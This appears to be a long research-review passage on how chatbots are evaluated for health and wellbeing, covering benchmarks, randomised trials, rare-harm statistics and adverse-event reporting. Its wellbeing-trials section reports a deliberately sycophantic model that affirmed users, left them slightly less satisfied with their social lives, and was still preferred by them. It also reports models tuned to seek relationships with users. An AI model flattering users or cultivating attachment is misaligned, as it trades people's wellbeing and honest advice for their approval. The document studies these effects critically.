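A randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, measured how much these omissions can matter. The team came from the Oxford group that had reviewed 445 benchmarks. Doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Nearly 1,300 members of the public had to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, for example whether to see a GP or go to A&E. Some used a language model, and a control group used whatever other method they liked, which for most was a search engine.

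The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were among the best available when the team ran the study in late 2024. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly, the models named the condition in 95% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56%. People using the same models named the condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in about 44%. They made no better decisions than the control group. People who used a search engine did better at naming the condition, with more than 40% correct.

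A benchmark of medical knowledge would have correctly shown that these models were nearly perfect at diagnosis. But much of the trouble arose in the conversations between participants and models. Participants often did not know which details mattered, and small differences in wording could change the advice completely. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, both mentioning a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst ever, and GPT-4o told that person to get help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it was a migraine and advised rest in a dark room. Following that advice could have been fatal. Participants also sometimes ignored a correct diagnosis, and many replies mixed good advice with bad.

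People quote the fall from 95% to under 35% in identifying the disease, but the smaller fall, from 56% to 44% in choosing the right care, may matter more. A patient who goes to hospital in time will usually be all right without knowing the name of the disease. The models chose the right care only 56% of the time even when tested without users, so a reader who looked just at the 95% would already have overestimated them.

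The participants were also acting out a scenario. A person who is really ill might describe the symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to describe them well. Choosing the right answer about an imaginary patient is a surrogate for getting better. The trial also did not measure wellbeing, and its test of finding the correct diagnosis does not apply to a lonely person talking to a chatbot. It does show that a model can score highly when working alone and still provide no benefit to the people using it.

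### Where the lost points went

In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026), Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues used the trial's data to find out how much of the fall a better benchmark could have predicted. They started from the benchmark result and made the test more like real use one step at a time.

| Who describes the problem, and how | Who gives the final answer | Correct condition | Points lost |
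|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor, in one complete message | The model | 95% | |
| A member of the public, in one message | The model | 83% | 12 |
| A member of the public, over several turns | The model | 64% | 19 |
| A member of the public, over several turns | The member of the public | 34% | 30 |

Raman and colleagues attribute the first 31 points to task assumptions. The benchmark assumed that users write like doctors and put everything in one message, which anyone can test with a sample of real conversations. They attribute the last 30 points to outcome assumptions, chiefly that the user will accept the model's answer. Conversations alone can't show whether users accept it, because they decide after reading the reply. By this account, about half the gap would remain however good the benchmark became.

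"About half" is a rough figure. Raman and colleagues warn that the size of each step depends on the order of the steps, and that numbers from a single trial may not apply elsewhere. In the table, the user's decision comes last and removes 47% of the answers that were still correct. Suppose each step always removes the same share of correct answers, whatever came before. If the user's decision came first, it would cut the 95% to about 50%, a loss of roughly 45 points, and the other two steps together would remove only about 16. The total loss would be the same, but the part that no benchmark can measure would be almost three quarters of it instead of half.

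The last 30 points are also a remainder that includes everything the two earlier steps failed to capture, such as participants who gave up, misread the question, or saw the right answer and rejected it. But the exact split doesn't change the basic finding that in many conversations the person got the condition wrong even though the model got it right.

### Help that health workers liked

A study in Nigeria suggests that asking users whether a product helped them can also mislead companies. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers 660 patients seen by community health workers with three years of training at two clinics in Kano. For each patient, the health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and then revised it. An on-site physician independently examined and treated each patient, so no patient's care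 depended on the model.

In 95% of encounters, the health workers reported that the model had helped them provide better care, and they changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients. The physicians compared the plans from before and after the model's comments without being told which was which. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans. That share was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

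Laboratory tests gave results that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After reading the model's comments, health workers dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was an improvement, but also one that would have been positive. They added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, but only one test in each group was positive. There were too few positives to show how well the model picked patients for testing. Still, the changes did not significantly increase the number of cases found, and treatment for the three conditions was no more accurate than before.

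Abaluck's team also asked academic doctors to judge the plans for 59 of the patients from written notes alone. They thought the model had reduced the share of plans with errors by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the reduction at under 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The academic doctors may have been right, since much of the disagreement concerned untreated high blood pressure, and they had more training in its long-term risks. But the gap matters for benchmarks like HealthBench, where the criteria come from clinicians who see only text, because a text can evidently look much better to a reader than to someone who knows the patient.

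Abaluck and colleagues could not measure whether patients recovered, because they compared two plans for each patient rather than assigning patients to different care, and nobody followed either plan. Their comparison is still more direct evidence about patient outcomes than the health workers' approval was.

### How much better benchmarks could fix

Developers can argue that this gap calls for better benchmarks, and they are right about the part that comes from unrealistic messages. A benchmark can use real users' messages, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, and run for several turns. In the Oxford-led trial, such a benchmark would have revealed roughly the first 31 of the 61 lost points before any user relied on the models.

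Such a benchmark can also show developers what to fix. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with vague messages, such as one from a patient who was vomiting and blamed food poisoning. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers added a short instruction telling the models to ask about danger signs first, this happened in none of the 12.

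The vomiting patient had diabetes and had skipped an insulin injection, which can be life-threatening. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medication in its first reply, and even with it only one did. Four cases are too few to compare models or to estimate how often this happens in practice, but they show that a benchmark can detect a fault in the conversation and confirm that a change has reduced it.

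No benchmark can show what people do after they close the chat, so Raman and colleagues want developers to follow benchmarks with studies of real users. The results could then improve the benchmarks. If a trial found that people act on one clear recommendation more often than on a list of eight, clinicians could write that into their rubrics, and the score would become a better surrogate, at least for similar products and users.

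To know how far to trust such a score, a company would need the kind of evidence statisticians collect for medical surrogates. Technology companies can gather it from the A/B tests they constantly run, which randomly assign each user a version of a product. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, proposes comparing the change in a model's score with the change in user behaviour across many past A/B tests. If the two have moved together closely enough, the company may release similar changes based on the score alone. Random errors in both measurements can make a strong relationship look weak. In Schultzberg's worked example, a score that explains 60% of the variation in outcomes appears to explain only 24%.

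Schultzberg tried the method on 183 past experiments from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines on its readers. Both measurements were precise, but the relationship between them was weak, so the method recommended a new A/B test in every case. In a related analysis of the same archive, Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* reports that a language model's predictions of how many readers would click captured only 39% of the real effect of changing a headline. Correcting the predictions against past experiments brought them into line with readers' behaviour, but the correction may not work for a kind of change the company has never tried.

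A company with a reliable score would still need to test changes on users. Once it releases changes based on the score alone, it no longer measures how they affect users, so the score could stop predicting those effects without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends running A/B tests on a random sample of such changes. That is easy for headlines, where readers click or don't click within seconds. Validating a wellbeing score this way would require many experiments with different versions of the company's chatbot, each lasting weeks.

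## What randomised studies of general-purpose chatbots found about wellbeing

In 2025 and 2026, several teams published experiments on general-purpose chatbots that followed ordinary people for between five days and a month. These experiments are the most direct evidence on whether an everyday assistant supports its users' wellbeing. But most compared one way of using a chatbot with another, so their results show, for example, whether a friendly model is better than a cool one, but seldom whether either is better than no chatbot. Kuta's trial of ChatMind and ChatGPT was an exception and found no significant gain in wellbeing from either.

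### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Seven of the researchers worked at the MIT Media Lab and four at OpenAI. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. According to the MIT Media Lab, the team registered the trial in advance and focused on loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

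In the revised version of their paper, Fang and colleagues report that none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect. The text group and the two voice groups had about 327 people each, which gave the trial about a 70% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations, and a higher chance after adjusting for people's starting scores. The trial could have missed a very small effect, but a company could not cite it as evidence that adding a voice makes its assistant better for people.

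The first version, from March 2025, gave a different impression. It reported that participants were on average less lonely after the study, especially with the engaging voice, and that long daily use could reinforce bad outcomes such as less socialising. Neither claim rests on a randomised comparison. Everyone used a chatbot, so nobody knows how lonely they would have been after four weeks without one. Participants also chose how long to talk each day. Those who talked more did worse, but this may be because lonely people talk to a chatbot more.

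Press coverage focused on heavy use. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune's *ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* that relying on ChatGPT for companionship "might be making you lonelier". In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use necessarily does harm.

Critics of the trial noted that participants used the chatbot for only 5.32 minutes a day on average, and that even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. It seems unlikely that so little conversation made people lonely, and more likely that people who already felt bad talked more. The critics proposed that researchers randomly assign how much people use the chatbot, which would settle whether heavier use causes loneliness.

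One of their objections goes too far. They imagined a very lonely participant whose score fell from 32, the highest possible, to 22. He would still be lonelier than most people, and they argued that if he had used the chatbot a lot, the analysis would count his loneliness against the chatbot. But Fang's team had adjusted for loneliness at the start, with a coefficient of 0.877. Someone who started at 32 should therefore finish about 10.5 points above someone who started at 20. If the second person stayed at 20, the first person's expected score would be about 30.5, so finishing at 22 would count as a success. However, the adjustment uses only the starting score, so it can't account for changes during the month. A man whose partner leaves him in the second week, for example, will probably become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

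The critics concluded that the trial's main finding was the average fall in loneliness. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so this finding has the same weakness they saw in the figures on heavy use. If five minutes a day is too little to cause loneliness, it is probably too little to reduce it.

It is hard to establish cause from observational studies of companion chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), a study of Character.AI users at two points in time, reports that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicts less contact with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Asking the same people twice helps establish which change came first, but it doesn't rule out a third cause, such as a move to a new city, that both reduces contact with friends and leads someone to use a chatbot.

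### Advice that people followed

In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a trial with a much better comparison. The participants, 2,302 British adults, each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). One of the nine groups talked about a hobby, and the other eight discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. Those eight differed in how much the model's instructions stressed safety, how concrete its advice was meant to be, and whether it had the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later.

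Among those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies, so discussing a problem raised the figure by only 16 points. Even so, GPT-4o clearly influenced what people reported doing. They followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice, and 62% of those with the most severe problems said they had acted on the chatbot's suggestions.

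Discussing a problem with the chatbot did not improve people's wellbeing. The researchers combined ten questionnaires and scales, including short forms of the PHQ and GAD, into one wellbeing score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower than the hobby group (95% interval from 0.15 to 0.03 lower). By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 points, with an interval that included zero. People who followed the advice felt better than those who ignored it, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were ready to make a change might have improved anyway.

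The trial also shows why reports of users getting worse need a control group. In every condition, about 6 to 8% of participants, or roughly 130 to 175 people in the whole trial, moved from below the clinical threshold for depression or anxiety to above it. A company that followed only the users who had asked for help would have seen dozens of them deteriorate within three weeks of talking to its model. It could not have known that people who had chatted about gardening were deteriorating at about the same rate.

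Luettgau and colleagues found that talking to GPT-4o about a problem for 20 minutes was no better than talking to it about a hobby. This null result answers a narrow question, since everyone in the trial had a conversation. An automated judge also screened every message and replaced those it considered harmful. On later review, 0.09% of the model's messages contained potentially harmful advice, and without the screening 22 participants would have seen at least one. The 0.09% figure is uncertain because the judge had learned from experts who often disagreed about what was harmful, with kappas between 0.11 and 0.35.

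### Friendliness in measured doses

The institute's other trial used a method from pharmacology, in which researchers give different people different doses of a drug and see how the response changes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied the chatbot's friendliness in the same way.

A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The team found a direction in those numbers that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user, by joking, claiming feelings and showing personal interest. They then pushed the model along it:

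h′ = h + λv

Here h is the model's internal state, v is the direction, and λ is the dose. The model was warmest at λ = 1, cold and formal at λ = −1, and behaved as usual at zero. This gave the researchers finer control than a written instruction, which a user can override. They made five versions of Llama 3.1 70B and checked with 297 people that each increase in λ made the model noticeably warmer without making it less coherent.

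In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people from the same pool had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later.

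In the first session, participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Their attachment to the warm models did not fade. People with a warm model reported being 6 points sadder when conversations ended than people with a cold one, and more of them wanted AI companionship in future. Engagement and attachment were both strongest at a moderate dose of warmth, about 0.5, because the warmest version put some people off.

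Over the month, 23% of participants came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues consider an early sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm model rather than a cold one, one additional person will show this pattern. They use the epidemiological term "number needed to harm" for this figure, but it counts a pattern in people's ratings, not an illness. Sadness at parting rose mainly in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

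None of this affected mental health. On a measure of emotional health that combined validated questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.05. Even the most favourable value is a quarter of what is conventionally called a small effect. For social health, which covered loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04, and its interval also included zero. These null results are far more precise than Rosie's, and they make it unlikely that a friendlier assistant is better for the average person over a month. They don't rule out benefits for very lonely people, who were only part of a sample chosen to resemble the British population.

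Discussing personal matters rather than politics unexpectedly left people with slightly worse emotional health at the end of the month, by 0.06 standard deviations. Luettgau's team had also found no benefit from discussing problems rather than hobbies, so neither large trial found that an assistant helps people more by getting them to talk about their troubles. The two teams shared several members, and independent researchers have not yet repeated the comparison.

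Kirk and colleagues conclude that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. That is a broader claim than the randomised results can support, because it depends on comparing people in the main trial with those who had only one conversation, and chance did not decide who joined which trial. On that comparison, moreover, people who had talked about politics for a month were slightly better off, by 0.09 standard deviations. (The paper gives an interval of 0.08 to 0.25, which is not centred on 0.09, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

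### Effects on other relationships

Two 2026 trials examined how chatbots affect people's interactions with each other. The larger, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic model that affirmed whatever they thought, a neutral model, a challenging model or no AI. Participants with a model discussed personal questions with it every other day for three weeks.

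At the end, the sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-world social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The effect was small (d = 0.20), and the researchers had registered the outcome as exploratory. The amount of time people spent with others did not change. Ibrahim and colleagues think the model raised people's expectations, because those who felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by their friends were less satisfied. This explanation is plausible, but how well understood people felt was not randomised, so this evidence is again correlational.

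Users preferred the sycophantic model, even though it had the worse result. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three models without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The most common reasons they gave were that it was easy to talk to and understood them best. A company that chose its model by user preference would have picked that model.

Google DeepMind ran the other trial itself. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot had access to the previous days' conversations, another's had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third's had no information about the user. Personalisation made no difference to how close people felt to the chatbot or to their confidence in their own abilities. In all three groups, people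 felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful with each day.

After five days, participants whose model had no personalisation or had memory were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice than before, but those whose model had a profile were not. The DeepMind team speculates that a model quoting from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and so makes a poorer substitute for a friend. The decline was not compared with a group that didn't use AI, so five days of questions about difficult relationships might have caused it, regardless of the chatbot.

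Another result from the same trial shows that comparisons between models are easy to misread. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. The memory model had no earlier sessions to draw on at that point, but Akbulut and colleagues point out that it did have instructions on how to personalise its replies, which may have changed its manner enough to explain the difference.

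Their paper also suggests a way to learn more from repeated measurements. Closeness to the chatbot and disclosure of personal information rose together over the five days. A cross-lagged analysis would test whether people who felt closer on one day disclosed more on the next, after allowing for how much they were already disclosing, and then test the reverse. This can show which change tends to come first, but researchers would still have to manipulate closeness or disclosure to show that one causes the other.

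### Products built for wellbeing

The clearest positive result comes from an app designed to improve wellbeing. According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), 486 undergraduates at three American institutions took part in a six-week trial of Flourish, an app that uses generative AI to deliver short wellbeing exercises. The control group was on a waitlist, as in the Therabot trial. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, covers what is evidently the same trial and reports improvements in both emotional and general wellbeing.

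The Flourish trial compared students who used the product with students on a waitlist, while the institute's trials compared participants with other people who were also talking to a chatbot. The difference in results therefore doesn't show that purpose-built products work and general assistants don't. Testing whether Flourish is better than a general assistant would take a trial like Kuta's, with one group using Flourish, one using a general assistant and one using neither.

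The results of other experiments in the same review depended heavily on what the chatbot was compared with. In one, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot did. The human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have given them an advantage.

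Results can look even better without a control group. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 305 users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where two of the four researchers worked. Depression scores fell by 0.93 standard deviations over ten weeks. The study included only people who had high scores at the start and completed at least one later questionnaire. Hull and colleagues acknowledge that recovery without treatment or a placebo effect could explain the improvement.

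Among the Ash users who improved, those who spent more time with the chatbot improved more, but in Fang's trial the heavier users did worse. Both results can be accurate, because people stay with a therapy app when it seems to be helping and turn to a general chatbot when they have nobody else to talk to. The link between time spent and wellbeing could therefore make a product look helpful or harmful depending on why its heaviest users came, so it is poor evidence of the product's effect either way.

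### Control groups that use AI anyway

Control groups that don't use AI are becoming difficult to arrange. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run experiments on how much AI improves people's performance at a task. Most of their work was in fields such as biology and software, but the problems they described apply equally to studies of wellbeing. Participants in the control group can open a chatbot on their phones at any time. Models may change during a study. People's skill with AI varies and improves, and what counts as life without the product keeps changing.

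The effect of the first problem is easy to calculate. If everyone benefits equally from using a chatbot, then

observed difference = true effect × (share using it in the treatment group − share using it in the control group)

Suppose a chatbot improves wellbeing by 0.20 standard deviations, everyone in the treatment group uses it, and 30% of the control group use something similar. The measured difference between the groups will be about 0.14, and researchers will need twice as many participants to detect it. In Kirk's sample, 8% of people were already using AI for company or emotional support every week. At that rate, the measured difference would still be 0.18. But a trial of lonely people would probably have more such users in its control group, and the number of people using AI this way is likely to grow.

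Researchers can at least ask what participants do outside the study. Akbulut's team did so, and their results held after they accounted for other AI use. Paskov and colleagues also list fixed model versions, agreed conventions for control groups, and training that brings participants to a similar level of skill. But trained participants no longer resemble the public. Skill may also matter for wellbeing, since experienced chatbot users in Luettgau's trial were more likely to follow the model's advice.

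One of the experts distinguished between how well people use AI now and how well they will use it in a few years. A trial measures the first, but a company releasing a product usually needs to know the second.

Nor is there any standard dose. The table compares how long people spent with a chatbot in the trials of general-purpose models.

| Trial | People | What chance decided | Time with the chatbot | Main result |
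|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang | 981 | Text or voice; type of topic | About 2.5 hours over four weeks | No significant differences |
| Luettgau | 2,302 | A problem or a hobby; three kinds of instruction | 20 minutes | No difference in wellbeing after two to three weeks |
| Kirk | 2,028 | Friendliness; topic; memory | 1.7 to 3.3 hours over four weeks | No effect of friendliness on mental health |
| Ibrahim | 1,364 | Sycophantic, neutral, challenging or no AI | A conversation every other day for three weeks | Slightly lower social satisfaction with sycophantic than neutral AI |
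| Akbulut | 992 | Memory, profile or neither | 1.3 to 1.7 hours over five days | No effect of personalisation on closeness |

Ash's users, who decided for themselves how long to talk, averaged nine hours. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every evening would pass the total for most of these trials within three days. The trials are good evidence about light use by ordinary adults, but they can't rule out benefits or harm from the much heavier use that worries parents and clinicians. If researchers suspected harm, an ethics committee would be unlikely to let them assign people to talk for an hour a day. They could more easily ask a randomly chosen group of heavy users to cut down.

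### Whether a benchmark would have predicted the results

Fang and colleagues published their trial in March 2025, before OpenAI released HealthBench and before the mental health benchmarks that followed it. Hull and colleagues, whose data run to September 2025, still complained that their field had no established benchmarks. But several measures of the models' behaviour existed by the time of the later trials, so we can ask what those measures would have led a developer to expect.

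Ratings of advice would have led the developer to expect a benefit. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit replies for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. GPT-4o was also the model in Luettgau's trial, where people who took its advice felt no better two weeks later than people who had discussed their hobbies. The experts may still have been right that the advice was good, because good career advice may take more than two weeks to help, or may improve a person's career without changing their mood.

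Safety scores would have predicted the trial's results better. The harmful-advice judge flagged very few of GPT-4o's messages, and on average people who discussed problems did not deteriorate more than others. These findings are consistent, but the researchers had removed the flagged messages, so the trial did not test their effects.

Tests for sycophancy would have identified Ibrahim's sycophantic model as the one to worry about. The developer could not have learned from those tests how large the effect would be, or that people would see their friends as much as before. User preferences, the developer's other likely source of evidence, would have favoured the sycophantic model.

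Kirk's trial allows the most direct comparison, because her team also built something close to a benchmark. They used GPT-4.1 to score 100 commercial and open models, released between 2023 and 2025, on how much they sought a relationship with the user, and placed their own five versions on the same scale. Newer models scored higher, and the typical 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28. A developer could have used this score to predict correctly that users would see a higher-scoring model as more of a friend. Predicting that attachment would also rise with the score would have been correct only up to a dose of about 0.5, after which attachment fell.

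The five versions differed greatly in warmth but hardly at all in their users' mental health after a month, so neither the score nor any other benchmark could have predicted which version was better for mental health. These trials are therefore limited evidence against benchmarks, since a score might still predict wellbeing among models that differ in a more important respect, such as whether they encourage people to see a friend or a doctor. No month-long trial has yet varied that as precisely as Kirk's team varied warmth.

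## Rare and serious harms and how they are recorded

In Shoshani's trial, 336 students used an AI platform for 12 weeks and none had a serious adverse effect. This doesn't show that the platform is safe for everyone. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if n people use a product and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n. For 336 students, that is about 0.9%.

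The rule follows from a short calculation. If each person's risk is p, the chance that all n people escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely it is that everyone escapes. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the formula for the largest risk that remains plausible. With the usual limit of 5%, it is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

About 106 people were assigned to Therabot, so the risk of a harm that none of them suffered could still have been as high as 2.8%. Among a billion users, a risk of one in 10,000 would mean 100,000 people harmed. To rule out a risk of that size, a company would need 30,000 users without a case, about four times as many people as took part in the five large trials of general-purpose chatbots combined.

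The calculation also assumes that researchers would have noticed every case. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many people they studied and for how long. For Woebot's 1.5 million users, the rule would put the risk of a serious adverse event below one in 500,000, but only if the company had learned of every case.

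Finding no cases of a harm may not be reassuring if the harm is normally very rare. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months without any liver failure. The rule of three puts the risk below one in 1,000 per year. If liver failure normally affects one person in 100,000 per year, the drug could still make it almost 100 times as common.

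Suicide and psychosis are even harder to study because they also happen to people who never use a chatbot, so researchers would have to compare the rates in trial groups with and without one. Suppose one participant in 10,000 would die by suicide within a year without a chatbot, and using one raised that rate by half. By a standard calculation, a trial would need roughly 800,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

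A benchmark can test a large number of cases far more easily than a clinical trial can, but many benchmarks contain few conversations about the most serious risks. Even if HealthBench's 19 conversations about suicide and self-harm were a random sample of such conversations, a model that handled all of them safely could still give a dangerous reply in about 15% of others. A developer could simulate 30,000 more conversations in a few days, which would make the sample large enough, but the developer would still not know whether the simulated users resembled real ones, or how many real users a dangerous reply would harm.

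### How medicine looks for harm after approval

Because trials miss rare harms, drug regulators keep collecting reports after a drug goes on sale. This requires everyone to agree on what to report. FDA's *Clinical Safety Data Management* (1995), an internationally agreed guideline, separates adverse events, which may have nothing to do with the drug, from "adverse drug reactions", which have at least a reasonable possibility of being caused by the drug.

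An adverse event is serious if it results in death, threatens life, requires or prolongs a hospital stay, or causes lasting disability or a birth defect. Doctors may also count other important events, and the guideline's examples include drug dependency. Severity is a separate measure of how intense an event is, so a severe headache is usually not a serious event. A chatbot user who has a dreadful night but recovers by morning may have had a severe event that was not serious, while two days in a psychiatric ward count as a serious event even if the user was calm throughout.

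The guideline also sets deadlines for companies that are still testing a drug. A company has seven days to tell regulators about an unexpected reaction that was fatal or life-threatening, and 15 days for other serious, unexpected reactions. It can file a first report once it has an identifiable patient, a suspect drug, an identifiable source and a serious, unexpected event that the drug may reasonably have caused.

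Once a drug is on sale, companies must pass on reports of harm they receive, and doctors and patients can send their own. Under guidance on the website of HHS, the US health department, any such volunteered report counts as a suspected reaction, even if the sender says nothing about the cause. According to Practical Neurology, the FDA used to process about six million reports a year across several databases. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, to replace them.

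Nobody could find a pattern by reading six million reports, so regulators use statistics to decide which to examine first. One common measure, the proportional reporting ratio, compares the share of reports about one product that mention a certain event with the share for all other products. No regulator runs a database of such reports for chatbots, but invented figures can show how the ratio would work.

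| | Reports of new or worse delusions | All other reports | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 12 | 388 | 400 |
| Other chatbots | 60 | 7,940 | 8,000 |

proportional reporting ratio = (12 / 400) / (60 / 8,000) = 3% / 0.75% = 4

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) lists a common set of thresholds for investigating further: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-square statistic of at least 4, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chatbot X meets all three, with a chi-square of about 20. Specialists would then read the 12 reports to see whether they had enough detail, resembled one another and pointed to a plausible cause.

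The ratio depends partly on how many other complaints a chatbot receives, so a ratio of 4 doesn't mean that Chatbot X is four times as dangerous. If its maker fixed a billing fault and 200 unrelated complaints disappeared, delusions would make up 12 of 200 reports and the ratio would rise to 8, although no more users had become deluded. The ratio can also miss a harm entirely, because if all chatbots caused delusions equally often, each would have a ratio of about 1.

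Cutroneo and colleagues consider such databases most useful for events that are rare, serious and often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. A few reports of such an event are informative because it seldom has another explanation. Delusions and suicidal crises have many possible causes besides chatbots, so a chatbot database would produce more false alarms, and its specialists would find them harder to dismiss.

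The biggest fault of these systems is that most reactions are never reported to them. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies in which the median rate of under-reporting was 94%. At that rate each report would represent about 17 reactions, but regulators can't just multiply by 17, because the rate varies between drugs and reactions. The FDA warns that its database contains duplicates and unverified claims, and that a report doesn't prove that the product caused the event. The reports also can't be used to calculate how often an event occurs, according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Reed Smith, because events may be under-reported and the agency lacks information on how often people use each product.

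Researchers often ignore these warnings. Cutroneo's team describes a growing number of papers that use reporting ratios to claim that a drug causes a reaction or is less safe than competing drugs, which some call "pharmacovigilance syndrome". People would likely make the same mistake with a public database of chatbot reports. Journalists could easily use it to rank chatbots by danger, and the most popular one would come first because it has the most users.

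### How trials of therapy have recorded harm

Clinical trials, too, often report harms poorly. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a study of reports of drug and other trials in six leading medical journals. Of these reports, 27.1% gave no information on severe adverse events, and 47.4% omitted the number of patients who had withdrawn because of one.

Jonsson and colleagues (2014) examined 132 trials of psychological treatments and found that only 28 (21%) gave any sign that researchers had monitored patients for harm. Trials of mental health apps did slightly better. Linardon and colleagues (2024) found that 55 of 171 (32%) reported on adverse events. Readers of the other 116 can't tell whether no participants were harmed or the researchers didn't check.

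Harms from psychotherapy can go unrecorded partly because they have no obvious equivalent of a rash or a failing liver. Patients may become more distressed for a while because they are facing something painful, because their illness is getting worse, or because the therapy is bad for them. The therapist is often best placed to notice harm but may be reluctant to blame the treatment. Researchers may also not ask about harm because they assume that talking cannot do much damage.

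Outcome questionnaires are not enough to record harms. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that quality-of-life scales can gauge overall wellbeing but can't replace a detailed look at safety. In *A Paradigm Shift in Progress*, Torous and Cipriani (2025) expect medical societies to develop their own measures for mental health AI and regard definitions of harm and adverse events as the most pressing need. Psychotherapists have also worked without such definitions, but that doesn't make a chatbot safer.

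### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

The largest published set of figures on chatbot users in distress comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated how many people showed signs of serious trouble in their conversations, and how much an update to the GPT-5 model had improved ChatGPT's replies. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated replies or advised OpenAI. OpenAI called a reply undesired if it didn't fully comply with the company's own written guides to good behaviour, which outside experts had reviewed.

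| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs of it in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with signs of it | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies as rated by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
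| Good replies in an automated test, before and after the update | 27% and 92% | 77% and 91% | 50% and 97% |

For suicide, the share of users includes only users who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes messages that hint at suicidal thoughts. Some users appear in more than one column.

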